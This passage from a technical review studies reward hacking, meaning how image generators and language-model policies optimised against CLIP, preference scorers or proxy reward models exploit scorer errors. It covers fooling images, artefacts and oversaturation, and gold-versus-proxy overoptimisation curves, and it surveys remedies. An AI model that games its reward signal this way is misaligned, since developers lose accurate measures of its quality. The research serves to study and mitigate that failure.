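In a search over raw pixels, each pixel can change independently of its neighbours. Thousands of tiny changes in different directions can together raise the score a lot without forming any visible shape. One remedy is to score many randomly altered copies of the image and use the average,

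$$\bar s(q,x) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[s(q,T(x))\right],$$

where $T$ is a random alteration such as a shift, a crop or some added noise. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves, while a picture of a dog still shows a dog.

*CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) measured how much this helps. It used CLIPDraw, a program that draws with curves and adjusts them to raise the CLIP score. Two other CLIP models were then used to match drawings to the 100 prompts they were made from. Without altered copies, the two models matched 2% and 1% of the drawings correctly, no better than chance, so drawing with curves instead of pixels was not enough on its own. With altered copies, and the same network behind the score, they matched 31% and 70%. The two models may share some errors with the original scorer because they are CLIP models too, but CLIPDraw had not optimised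 the drawings against them.

Another remedy is to search over the inputs of an image generator. In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) did this with VQGAN, which builds pictures from a learned set of visual elements. They adjusted its input by gradient ascent to raise the CLIP score, averaging over altered copies of the image at each step. Without this averaging, the generator produced unstructured images. Averaging made them more coherent but left patches of unwanted texture, which a penalty on large input values reduced.

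People rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well pictures generated from 12 prompts matched the text. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, compared with 2.7 for minDALL-E, a model trained to generate pictures from text. Crowson and colleagues chose the prompts themselves, but they gave minDALL-E an advantage by using its best picture out of five. They also made pictures in the styles of six artists and submitted them to Google's reverse image search. In each case the most similar image was a real painting by that artist, so the resemblance was not limited to CLIP's scores.

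Freiberger and colleagues' evolutionary search also used a decoder, but its images were unrecognisable. No picture could have matched ten different paintings at once, and the search used neither altered copies of its images nor a penalty on unusual inputs. Searching through a generator favours natural-looking images only as far as the generator's inputs stay ordinary.

A diffusion model gives more direct access to the prior. It is a network trained to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a new one by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In effect, it learns which small changes would make a noisy picture more probable. For the KL-penalised optimum $\pi_b$, the gradient of the log probability is

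$$\nabla\log \pi_b(x) = \nabla\log P(x) + \frac{1}{b}\nabla s(q,x).$$

Raw-pixel ascent uses only the second term. Guided diffusion approximates the sum, by adding the gradient of the score to each denoising step.

To test this approach, Crowson and colleagues compared ratings for two versions of GLIDE, a diffusion model from OpenAI. The version guided by CLIP averaged 3.3 for matching the prompt, while a version with another kind of guidance averaged 2.3. With a strong prior, following the CLIP score seems to have made the pictures match their prompts better, although the test had only 12 prompts and the two versions may have differed in other ways.

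### Recognisable images from an ordinary scorer

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP models without any generator. They built each image from a stack of grids, from a single colour value up to 224 by 224 pixels. If $p_r$ is the grid at resolution $r$, then

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}(p_r)\right),$$

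where resizing stretches every grid to full size and the tanh function keeps the pixel values in range. Gradient ascent then adjusts all the grids at once.

The effect is easiest to see if resizing copies each coarse value to the $m$ pixels it covers. Ignoring the tanh, the gradient for the coarse value is the sum of the gradients for those pixels. If they all equal $\gamma$, one step of size $\eta$ changes the coarse value, and so every pixel it covers, by $m\eta\gamma$. Adjusting the pixels separately would change each by only $\eta\gamma$. If half the gradients are $\gamma$ and half are $-\gamma$, they cancel and the coarse value does not change. Broad shapes therefore grow much faster than fine noise.

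Fine noise is still possible, because the finest grid has a separate value for every pixel. The method changes the path of the search but does not rule out any image. Olah and colleagues made the same point about a related technique that slows down changes in fine detail. That technique can affect which local maximum of the score the search reaches, but it does not change where the maxima are.

Fort and Whitaker also added noise and random shifts to the images and combined three CLIP models. In their example pictures, optimising raw pixels alone produced noise, adding altered copies and several models produced some structure, and adding the grids produced a coherent picture. They report that one CLIP model is enough and that the extra models improve quality only slightly.

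The evidence that the images look natural consists mostly of examples, without human ratings. Fort and Whitaker also measured how the strength of detail varies with its fineness and found the pattern typical of natural images. This is a weak test, because scrambling the positions of the details can destroy the picture without changing this measure. They acknowledge that quality varies between prompts and runs, that some CLIP models work badly for no obvious reason, and that they have no complete theory of why the method works.

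They also had to change what they were maximising. For many pictures they subtracted a fraction of the score for "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tended to favour images that spelled out the caption. Constraints against fine noise don't prevent this, because an image of the words "volcanic eruption" isn't noise and may look natural, even though it is a poor response to a request for a photograph of an eruption.

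The result is still important evidence that CLIP has learned something about how objects look, even though raw-pixel searches produce noise. CLIP's gradients contain enough information about volcanoes to produce a recognisable one, and CLIP gives high scores to such images as well as to scrambled pixels.

### Repairing the scorer or steering the search

Ganz and Elad changed the scorer itself by applying adversarial training to CLIP, solving

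$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,q)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 1.5} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,g(q)\bigr),$$

where $\delta$ is the alteration that makes a picture match its caption as badly as possible, $\theta$ stands for the image network's parameters and $L$ is a loss that falls as picture and caption become more similar. The limit of 1.5 allows a typical change of only about one step on the 0 to 255 scale for each colour value. They called the resulting model CLIPAG. Its gradients show shapes related to the caption, whereas those of ordinary CLIP look meaningless.

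In the CLIPDraw test without altered copies, the two judges matched 19% and 32% of CLIPAG's drawings to the right prompt, compared with 2% and 1% for ordinary CLIP. With altered copies, CLIPAG's figures rose to 52% and 72%. The change to the scorer clearly helped, but altered copies helped ordinary CLIP even more. Salvatore and colleagues' work on small classifiers is also a reason for caution, since even the most robust ones produced recognisable samples for only a few classes.

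CLIPAG can also produce recognisable pictures by gradient ascent on pixels, though Ganz and Elad still used altered copies and started from a rough image chosen to suit the caption. On COCO captions, the pictures scored 34.7 on a CLIP-based measure of match, above the 33.2 of CogView, a much larger generator. But their Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, was 42.3, worse than CogView's 27.1. Ganz and Elad suggest that the cause may be CLIPAG's bias towards colourful, artistic images, which would draw the search away from ordinary photographs. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes CLIPAG's results as often unrealistic, and argues that it relies heavily on altered copies because the gradients from a single view are not informative enough.

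Adding an existing fooling image to a photo library can test whether a method has repaired the scorer or only improved the search. VQGAN-CLIP and Direct Ascent Synthesis leave CLIP's parameters unchanged, so the fooling image would keep its high score and still rank first. These methods protect only people who use them to search. CLIPAG is an attempt to repair the scorer, but its training covers only small changes to real photographs.

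Averaging the score over altered copies of an image steers a search towards images that still score well when altered. A retrieval system could also rank images by this average, which would lower the rank of images whose scores drop when altered. Freiberger and colleagues found that blurring any one region of their fooling images reduced the scores for the targeted titles by 0.1 to 0.2. This defence is only partial, because Zhang and colleagues were able to make hubs that withstood such alterations.

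It is uncertain whether the highest-scoring image for an ordinary scorer is noise or a recognisable picture, but the available comparisons point towards noise. Nguyen and colleagues found that a penalty made the images from gradient ascent more recognisable but slightly reduced the classifier's confidence. Freiberger and colleagues' raw-pixel image scored far higher than the one from the decoder, although the decoder search did not use gradients. Fort and Whitaker's Direct Ascent Synthesis produced recognisable pictures, but they stopped after only 100 steps, and Olah and colleagues observed that the scores of feature visualisations keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially. The recognisable pictures may therefore be high-scoring images that are easy to reach early on, and a longer search might find noise that scores higher.

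## Experiments that train image generators against a score

Unlike a search over pixels or generator inputs, which produces one picture, training against a score changes the generator itself, so an error in the scorer can affect the response to every later prompt. Developers train language models in a similar way, so these experiments are the closest test of the comparison with retrieval. The image papers usually call overoptimisation "reward hacking".

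### How one training step works

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats each denoising step of a diffusion model as a decision by a policy and scores only the finished picture. Its method, DDPO, makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. It needs only the scores, not the scorer's gradients.

Much of the later work uses a variant called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and the scorer rates each of them. If $s_i$ is the score of picture $i$, and $\bar s$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, the picture's advantage is

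$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma}.$$

The update makes pictures with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If four pictures score 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same advantages, because only a picture's relative position in the group matters. *GARDO* (2025) sets out the full objective, which also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and adds a KL penalty for moving away from the original generator. Each new group comes from the changed generator, so the selection compounds over hundreds of steps.

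The other approach passes the scorer's gradient into the generator. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced a version called DRaFT. It works out how each pixel should change to raise the score, then uses the chain rule to find the changes to the generator's parameters $\theta$ that would have that effect:

$$\nabla_\theta\, s(q,x_\theta) = \left(\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x\, s(q,x_\theta).$$

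The last factor is the same pixel gradient that produced noise in raw-pixel searches. Here it can change a picture only through the generator's parameters, so at first the results remain roughly the kind of picture the generator already makes.

In one DRaFT run, the generator kept producing much the same high-scoring image. The DRaFT paper attributed this to deficiencies in the scorer. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disagrees, and proves that a generator trained only to maximise its expected score will collapse in this way whatever the scorer. The formula for the regularised optimum gives the same result as the penalty goes to zero. Both explanations can be right, because they concern different faults. A generator trained against a perfect scorer could still repeat one excellent picture of a dog, and the fault would lie in the objective.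 If the repeated picture is a bad one, the scorer is also at fault.

### What the scorers learned from

CLIP was trained on web images, most of them made by people, but preference scorers such as HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices between generated images. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that many of these generated images came from generators that are now outdated. HPSv3, a newer scorer, was also trained on real images and the outputs of more advanced generators.

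The distribution shift in these experiments is therefore mostly from the outputs of older generators to those of a newer, optimised one. A preference scorer can fail even when its training data includes generated images.

Part of this shift appears before any optimisation. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports how often various scorers pick the image that people preferred. HPSv2 was right for 83.3% of pairs in HPDv2, an older test set, but only 65.3% in HPDv3, which contains images from more recent generators. HPSv3, which was trained on HPDv3 data, fell only from 85.4% to 76.9%. The newer pairs may be harder, but that would not explain why HPSv2 lost about twice as much accuracy as HPSv3. An ordinary CLIP model scored 65.1% on HPDv2 and 48.6% on HPDv3, no better than guessing on the newer images.

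### Gains on one score and losses on others

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the image generator Janus-Pro against several scorers, for about 3,000 steps each. The scorers were HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture; and ORM, a language model with image input, trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. A further run combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

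The study tracked eight scores during training, including the ones it trained on. Training against HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but the images became clearly worse at showing the right objects and matching the prompt. Training against the detector or ORM raised the training score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and a measure of image quality. Three other general-purpose scores (PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward) did not rise consistently in any run. In the HPS run, the scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Combining HPS with the detector gave smaller but steadier gains.

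The pictures changed in ways that fit these numbers. HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and the detector and ORM produced simple scenes with centred objects. Every run also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why the scorers allowed these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair shared a prompt, but people had labelled one picture as containing artefacts. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, and the aesthetic score did so in 42%. ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers, had an accuracy of 68%, with ties counted as half. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs.

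The faults had little effect on most of these scorers' scores, whereas a fooling image has a feature that raises its score. A scorer that is insensitive to the number of arms can still rank photographs well in retrieval, because almost nobody in a photo library has three arms. But a generator can easily draw a third arm, and training it against that scorer does not penalise the error.

It isn't clear how many of the faults training caused. Hong and colleagues tracked a score for freedom from artefacts, and training against any of the existing scorers didn't meaningfully raise it. Training may therefore have mostly left the original generator's faults in place. Ratings by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, are also more mixed. The table shows its ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for consistency with the prompt and for realism. The last column is for runs that added a remedy called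 ArtifactReward.

| Trained against | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Realism, 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

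Every scorer improved the small generator on both measures. With the large generator, HPS lowered both measures, although GPT-4o's rating for aesthetics rose from 0.553 to 0.653. This may be because the large generator's images already had most of the qualities that HPS can detect. The run that combined scorers did better than the original at both sizes, so combining them worked fairly well on these ratings. Hong and colleagues call it only a partial remedy because the oversaturated colours remained.

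ArtifactReward is an extra score, equal to the probability that Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question automatically, without retraining the model. With the improved wording, ArtifactReward picked the clean picture in 80% of the pairs. The other scorers did much worse, but none had been tuned for this task.

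Adding ArtifactReward raised the realism rating in every run. For the large generator trained on HPS, the gain more than reversed the loss, but the aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582. Ratings from a different pair of model judges showed almost no overall change when ArtifactReward was added to HPS and the detector on the large generator. People labelled the artefact pairs but did not rate the trained generators, so all of these results depend on ratings by other models. ArtifactReward also ranked the wrong picture higher in 39 pairs, and a longer run might exploit whatever caused those mistakes.

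### Whether better ranking delays the failure

Yang and colleagues built a scorer, DiT-Reward, that was more accurate than HPSv3, and then trained a generator against it. They built it from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, on the theory that a network that can produce images must already represent much of what makes them good. They fed Stable Diffusion's internal activations into a small added network that outputs a score, and trained both networks on the same human choices used to train HPSv3. DiT-Reward chose the image people preferred in 77.6% of HPDv3 pairs, the highest of the models compared, and beat HPSv3 on all four test sets by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

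They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large against each scorer with the same settings, including groups of 16 pictures and a KL penalty. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated pictures for 2,048 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The averages below cover 18 checkpoints up to step 1,080.

| Judge | Original generator | Trained against HPSv3 | Trained against DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
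| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.53 | 6.61 | 7.02 |

Both judges gave DiT-Reward's generator the higher rating at every checkpoint, mostly for realism, detail and visual quality. HPSv3's generator was slightly better at following the prompt. On average, GPT-5 rated HPSv3's generator worse than the same generator before this training.

Even so, reward hacking became visible in both runs around step 1,020. Faces and objects became stiff and faced the viewer, the images contained more and more invented details, and pictures for different prompts grew more alike. In the DiT-Reward run, the training score kept rising after the judges' ratings had peaked. HPSv3 also led to excessive contrast and saturation, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours and unrequested faces. Both scorers had learned from the same human choices, so these differences must come from the networks or their earlier training.

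Training against the scorer that ranked images better therefore gave better pictures along the way but did not obviously delay the failure. This is a weak test of the general idea, because the scorer's advantage was only 0.7 points on HPDv3 and Yang and colleagues judged the onset by eye. A much more accurate scorer might last longer before failing. The result fits Gui and colleagues' warning that average accuracy can miss errors among the very highest scores, which optimisation pushes outputs towards.

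### What human judges saw

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open generator, against a version of HPS with several methods, then had people rate the results. ReFL and DRaFT-LV pass gradients through the scorer, while DanceGRPO uses only the scores of groups of sampled images. Shen and colleagues developed Direct-Align and SRPO themselves. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation, and five people rated the picture for each of 500 prompts. The last two columns give the share of "excellent" ratings.

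| Method | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward | Realism | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

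The first four methods all raised HPS, but none increased the share of pictures that people found excellent overall. DRaFT-LV's small drop could be due to chance, but the other three did noticeably worse than the original generator. All four also scored higher than the original on PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training. A developer who used those two scorers as an independent check would have concluded that training had worked. But scores on GenEval, which tests whether a picture shows the objects the prompt describes, fell for all four. Preference scorers seem to share some of their errors, so a rise in several of them is poor evidence of better pictures.

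These results also don't support a hypothesis that Hong and colleagues cite from earlier work, that methods with access to the scorer's gradients are more prone to reward hacking. DanceGRPO's overall rating falls between those of the two gradient methods, ReFL and DRaFT-LV. The comparison is rough because Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of the gradient methods, and DanceGRPO used at least 20 times as much computing time.

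Direct-Align, the first of SRPO's two components, makes it possible to train the early denoising steps, which settle a picture's layout. Older gradient methods train only the late steps, which settle colour and texture, because tracing gradients back through the whole process is unstable and takes a lot of computation. Many known scorer biases concern colour and texture. Shen and colleagues list a leaning towards red in HPSv2, towards purple in PickScore and towards overexposure in ImageReward. Direct-Align adds known noise to a finished picture, has the generator remove a small part of it, and subtracts the rest exactly. The scorer therefore receives a clean picture even when the generator was working on a very noisy one. When annotators compared pictures for 200 prompts, they marked the results of late-only training as hacked more often than the others.

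The second component changes the score. SRPO scores each picture against two versions of the prompt, for instance one that begins "Realistic photo" and one that begins "CG Render". Training maximises the difference,

$$r(x) = f(x)\cdot\bigl(g(q^+) - g(q^-)\bigr),$$

where $f$ and $g$ give the picture and text embeddings, as before, $q^+$ is the prompt with the wanted quality and $q^-$ the prompt with the unwanted one. If reddish pictures score higher whatever the text, redness adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out.

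People rated the result far higher than the original, while its HPS score did not change. Shen and colleagues report no reward hacking and credit Direct-Align for this, but their own table suggests that the relative score was responsible, since human judges rated Direct-Align without it below the original. They trained for only 10 minutes on 32 graphics processors, so the experiment does not show what a much longer run would do. The relative score cancels only the errors that its two prompts share, and SRPO still produced grid-like artefacts for the "cyberpunk" style, which was rare in the scorer's training data.

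### Changing how scores turn into updates

Other remedies keep the scorers and change how training uses them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trace reward hacking to the division by $\sigma$ in the formula for the advantage. Scorers often give nearly equal scores to pictures for the same prompt. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation then turns trivial differences into large advantages, which Wang and colleagues call illusory. Their method has a separate model compare every pair of pictures in the group. Each picture's score is its win rate,

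$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of comparisons won by picture } i}{G-1},$$

where $G$ is the size of the group.

This can't fully explain why the method works. Four pictures in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Pref-GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so the pictures get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however slight the real differences between them. Scores of 0.30 to 0.33 gave the same advantages. Win rates do remove the extra credit for an extreme score, which limits the benefit of finding a picture that the scorer greatly overrates. If the top picture had scored 0.40 instead of 0.33, its ordinary advantage would have been 1.70, but its advantage from win rates would still be 1.34.

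Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, generating eight images per prompt. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score how well the trained generators followed 600 new prompts. The original generator scored 61.3. Training against HPSv2 lowered this to 58.8, while HPSv2 with CLIP raised it to 61.8, UnifiedReward to 63.6, and Pref-GRPO, which uses pairwise comparisons, to 69.5. In the published examples, training against HPSv2 made images oversaturated and training against UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark, while Pref-GRPO kept the original look. Some of Pref-GRPO's gain may come from a better judge, because its comparisons were made by UnifiedReward-Think, a different model from the one that gave single scores. The study had no human ratings. Three scorers not used in training gave Pref-GRPO the highest scores, but they also scored the HPSv2 version above the original, the same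 pattern as in Shen and colleagues' table.

A second explanation is that training uses the same final score for every denoising step. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that early steps are too noisy to be closely related to the final score, and that late steps can raise it only by exaggerating details. Their method therefore optimises preference only in the middle stage. Like Shen and colleagues, they consider late steps dangerous, but they disagree about the value of early ones. They also compare methods at the same aesthetic score and report that theirs does better on automatic measures of fidelity, diversity and richness. Matching the score is a useful precaution because a method can otherwise avoid reward hacking simply by optimising less.

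Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, offer a third account. The highest score that a good picture can reach differs from prompt to prompt. A common training loss ignores this and uses one constant target $C$ for all prompts:

$$L(x) = C - \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x),$$

where $s_k$ are the scores and $w_k$ their weights. Ba and colleagues argue that a shared target makes reward hacking inevitable for some prompts. The constant has no effect on the gradient of this loss, so its value can't be what does the damage. The more likely problem is that nothing tells training to stop once a prompt's pictures are as good as they can be, after which only errors can raise the score further.

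The method sets such a stopping point. Before training, the original generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt. The targets are the scores of the pictures on the Pareto frontier. A picture is on the frontier if no other picture does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. Each new picture is then paired with a target by optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total distance. This first stage therefore aims for roughly what selecting from 50 samples could already achieve. A later stage raises the targets using better pictures found during training.

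Ba and colleagues also blame weak scorers. On two sets of human choices, CLIP agreed with people 60.3% of the time and HPS 72.9%, while two newer scorers, ICT and HP, reached 87.6% and 88.5%. After 400 steps of training against CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and the ICT score by 6.2%, but the HPS score had fallen by 2.8% and the HP score by 4.4%. Their method uses GPT-4o to look for early signs of collapse, then drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples.

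In a test with ten annotators and 300 prompts, the annotators preferred the resulting pictures to those of the original generator 76.3% of the time. They preferred them 79.6% of the time to pictures from a generator trained on all four scorers with fixed weights, and 61.3% of the time to pictures from one trained on HP alone. The generator trained on one accurate scorer therefore came closest, which is some evidence that accuracy helps when the difference is large. Only 17.1% of the new pictures beat the original on all four scores. The average CLIP score rose from 0.337 to 0.353, but the new picture had the higher CLIP score only 43.6% of the time, so a developer could rate the new generator as better or worse on CLIP depending on which figure they use.

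### Bringing natural images back into training

Most remedies so far restrict the search or correct the score. Another approach adds images from outside the generator to training, which restores something like the natural-data prior. Shen and colleagues tried a version of SRPO that starts from real photographs instead of the generator's own images. They report a further large gain in realism, but support it only with examples.

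*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) updates the scorer during the generator's training. The scorer learns to tell high-quality reference images from the generator's current outputs, while the generator learns to score well. If the generator finds a trick that the reference images don't share, the scorer can learn to recognise it. The method retrains the scorer whenever generated images score higher on average than the reference images, which it treats as a possible sign of reward hacking. Freiberger and colleagues' fooling images would have met this condition, since they scored far above the real paintings. Retraining CLIP once left it open to new fooling images, a weakness that repeated retraining addresses. The protection depends on the reference set, because training would pull the generator towards the characteristics of those images, whether they are photographs or another generator's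 outputs.

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes DDRL, a method that averages the KL penalty over the data rather than over the generator's outputs. The usual penalty heavily penalises images that the original generator would almost never make. DDRL's penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,\pi)$, applies to real images that the generator has become unlikely to make.

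This term is good at preventing the generator from forgetting kinds of picture, but on its own it does little to prevent new artefacts. Suppose a generator reproduces the data perfectly nine times out of ten and makes artefacts the rest of the time. The penalty is $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.11 nats, however unnatural the artefacts are. The survey reports that DDRL has worked at industrial scale, so the term may help in other ways, such as by keeping the generator close to the data throughout training. GARDO, which the survey also covers, targets unfamiliar pictures more directly by penalising samples for which the scorer's estimate is uncertain.

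Developers still write checks for particular faults. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that some scorers encourage unrequested, garbled text, and added a reward that checks each picture for it. For faults that are a matter of degree, it checks whether the fault is stronger in the new picture than in one that the frozen original generator made for the same prompt. These checks cover only faults that developers already know about, so a new fault can spread until somebody looks at the pictures.

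## Experiments on language reward models: selecting samples and training the policy

Researchers have used the same language reward model both for best-of-N sampling, which is close to retrieval, and for training the policy. Experiments show that true value can fall after selection alone as well as after training, so this failure does not mark a clear boundary between retrieval and optimisation.

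### A gold model in place of people

Measuring true value would require people to judge a huge number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead treated the score from another reward model as the true value. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback.

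The policy was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

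They plotted the results against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d).$$

The constants $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ depend on the proxy. The second formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

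The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a'/b'-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, so it declines more gradually. But in best-of-N, KL divergence grows very slowly with the number of answers. If true value peaked at 1,000 answers, it would return to zero at about 50 billion according to the formula, far more than anyone has tested.

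Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. They then tested it with up to 60,000 answers, where best-of-N selection is about 10 nats from the starting policy, and it predicted the gold scores accurately. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

### Selection and training compared

Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. In best-of-N, every answer came from the unchanged policy, which had also generated the answers in the proxies' training data, and selection could make no answer more than 60,000 times as likely. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without further training of the policy, even when the proxy was trained on that policy's own answers.

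The size of the training set helps to explain this. The 90,000 training comparisons contained at most 180,000 answers, spread over a broad range of prompts. A proxy would have been trained on few answers, if any, to a given prompt, and probably on nothing like the highest-scoring answer out of 60,000. Selection alone can cause a distribution shift because it picks out very rare answers, even when they come from the same source as the training data.

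Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling did for the same gain. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly doubles $d$, whereas going from best-of-1,000 to best-of-2,000 raises it by about 6%.

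The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-N but reached a higher peak gold score, so in this experiment it would have been the better method if stopped at that peak. It may have peaked higher because it can make the policy better at producing good answers, while best-of-N can only select from answers the policy already gives.

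This is the opposite of the result in the theoretical example with three kinds of picture, where best-of-1,000 beat every KL-penalised policy. That example assumed training finds the exact optimum, which a real run may not do. Best-of-N is still safer for a developer who doesn't know where the peak is, because overshooting it by much takes a very large number of extra samples, whereas a training run can overshoot just by continuing.

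### Why KL divergence is a poor common measure of search

KL divergence includes every change in the policy, even changes that do not affect the score. Suppose a policy writes "OK" half the time and "okay" the other half, and training happens to make it always write "OK". This adds 0.69 nats without changing the proxy score or the true value. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats, as much as choosing the best of about 2,800 answers.

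A policy can also change in a harmful way while its KL divergence from the original policy stays small. If it starts to produce a one-in-a-billion artefact 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is only about 0.15 nats. Best-of-2 sampling, which picks the higher-scoring of two answers, gives about 0.19 nats, so a KL limit that allows it would also allow this policy.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. It works better for comparisons within one method. For example, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold score but gained less from optimisation.

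They also measured the effect of a KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so stopping the unpenalised run early would have achieved the same result. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores, so they left it out of their other experiments.

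Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, so it may not apply to other set-ups. PPO itself also keeps each new policy close to a recent one. This seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty for distance from the starting policy, but the researchers did not know why.

### Larger reward models and more preference data

Larger proxies did better under both methods. For reinforcement learning, the same $a'$ fitted every proxy size, and only $b'$ fell as the proxies grew. Because the peak is at $d = e^{a'/b'-1}$, a modest fall in $b'$ can move it to a much larger $d$. For example, if a 20% fall in $b'$ raises $a'/b'$ from 2 to 2.5, the KL divergence at the peak increases by a factor of about 2.7.

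More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether the loss comes from a larger model or from more data.

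Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow and $M$ is the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

They derived this from a simplified model in which the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all answers relevant. The gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy then has two upper limits:

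$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}, \qquad \Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

The first limit applies because a policy that has moved only $K$ nats can't concentrate much on the best answers. The second limit depends on how many answers the comparisons cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answers, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$.

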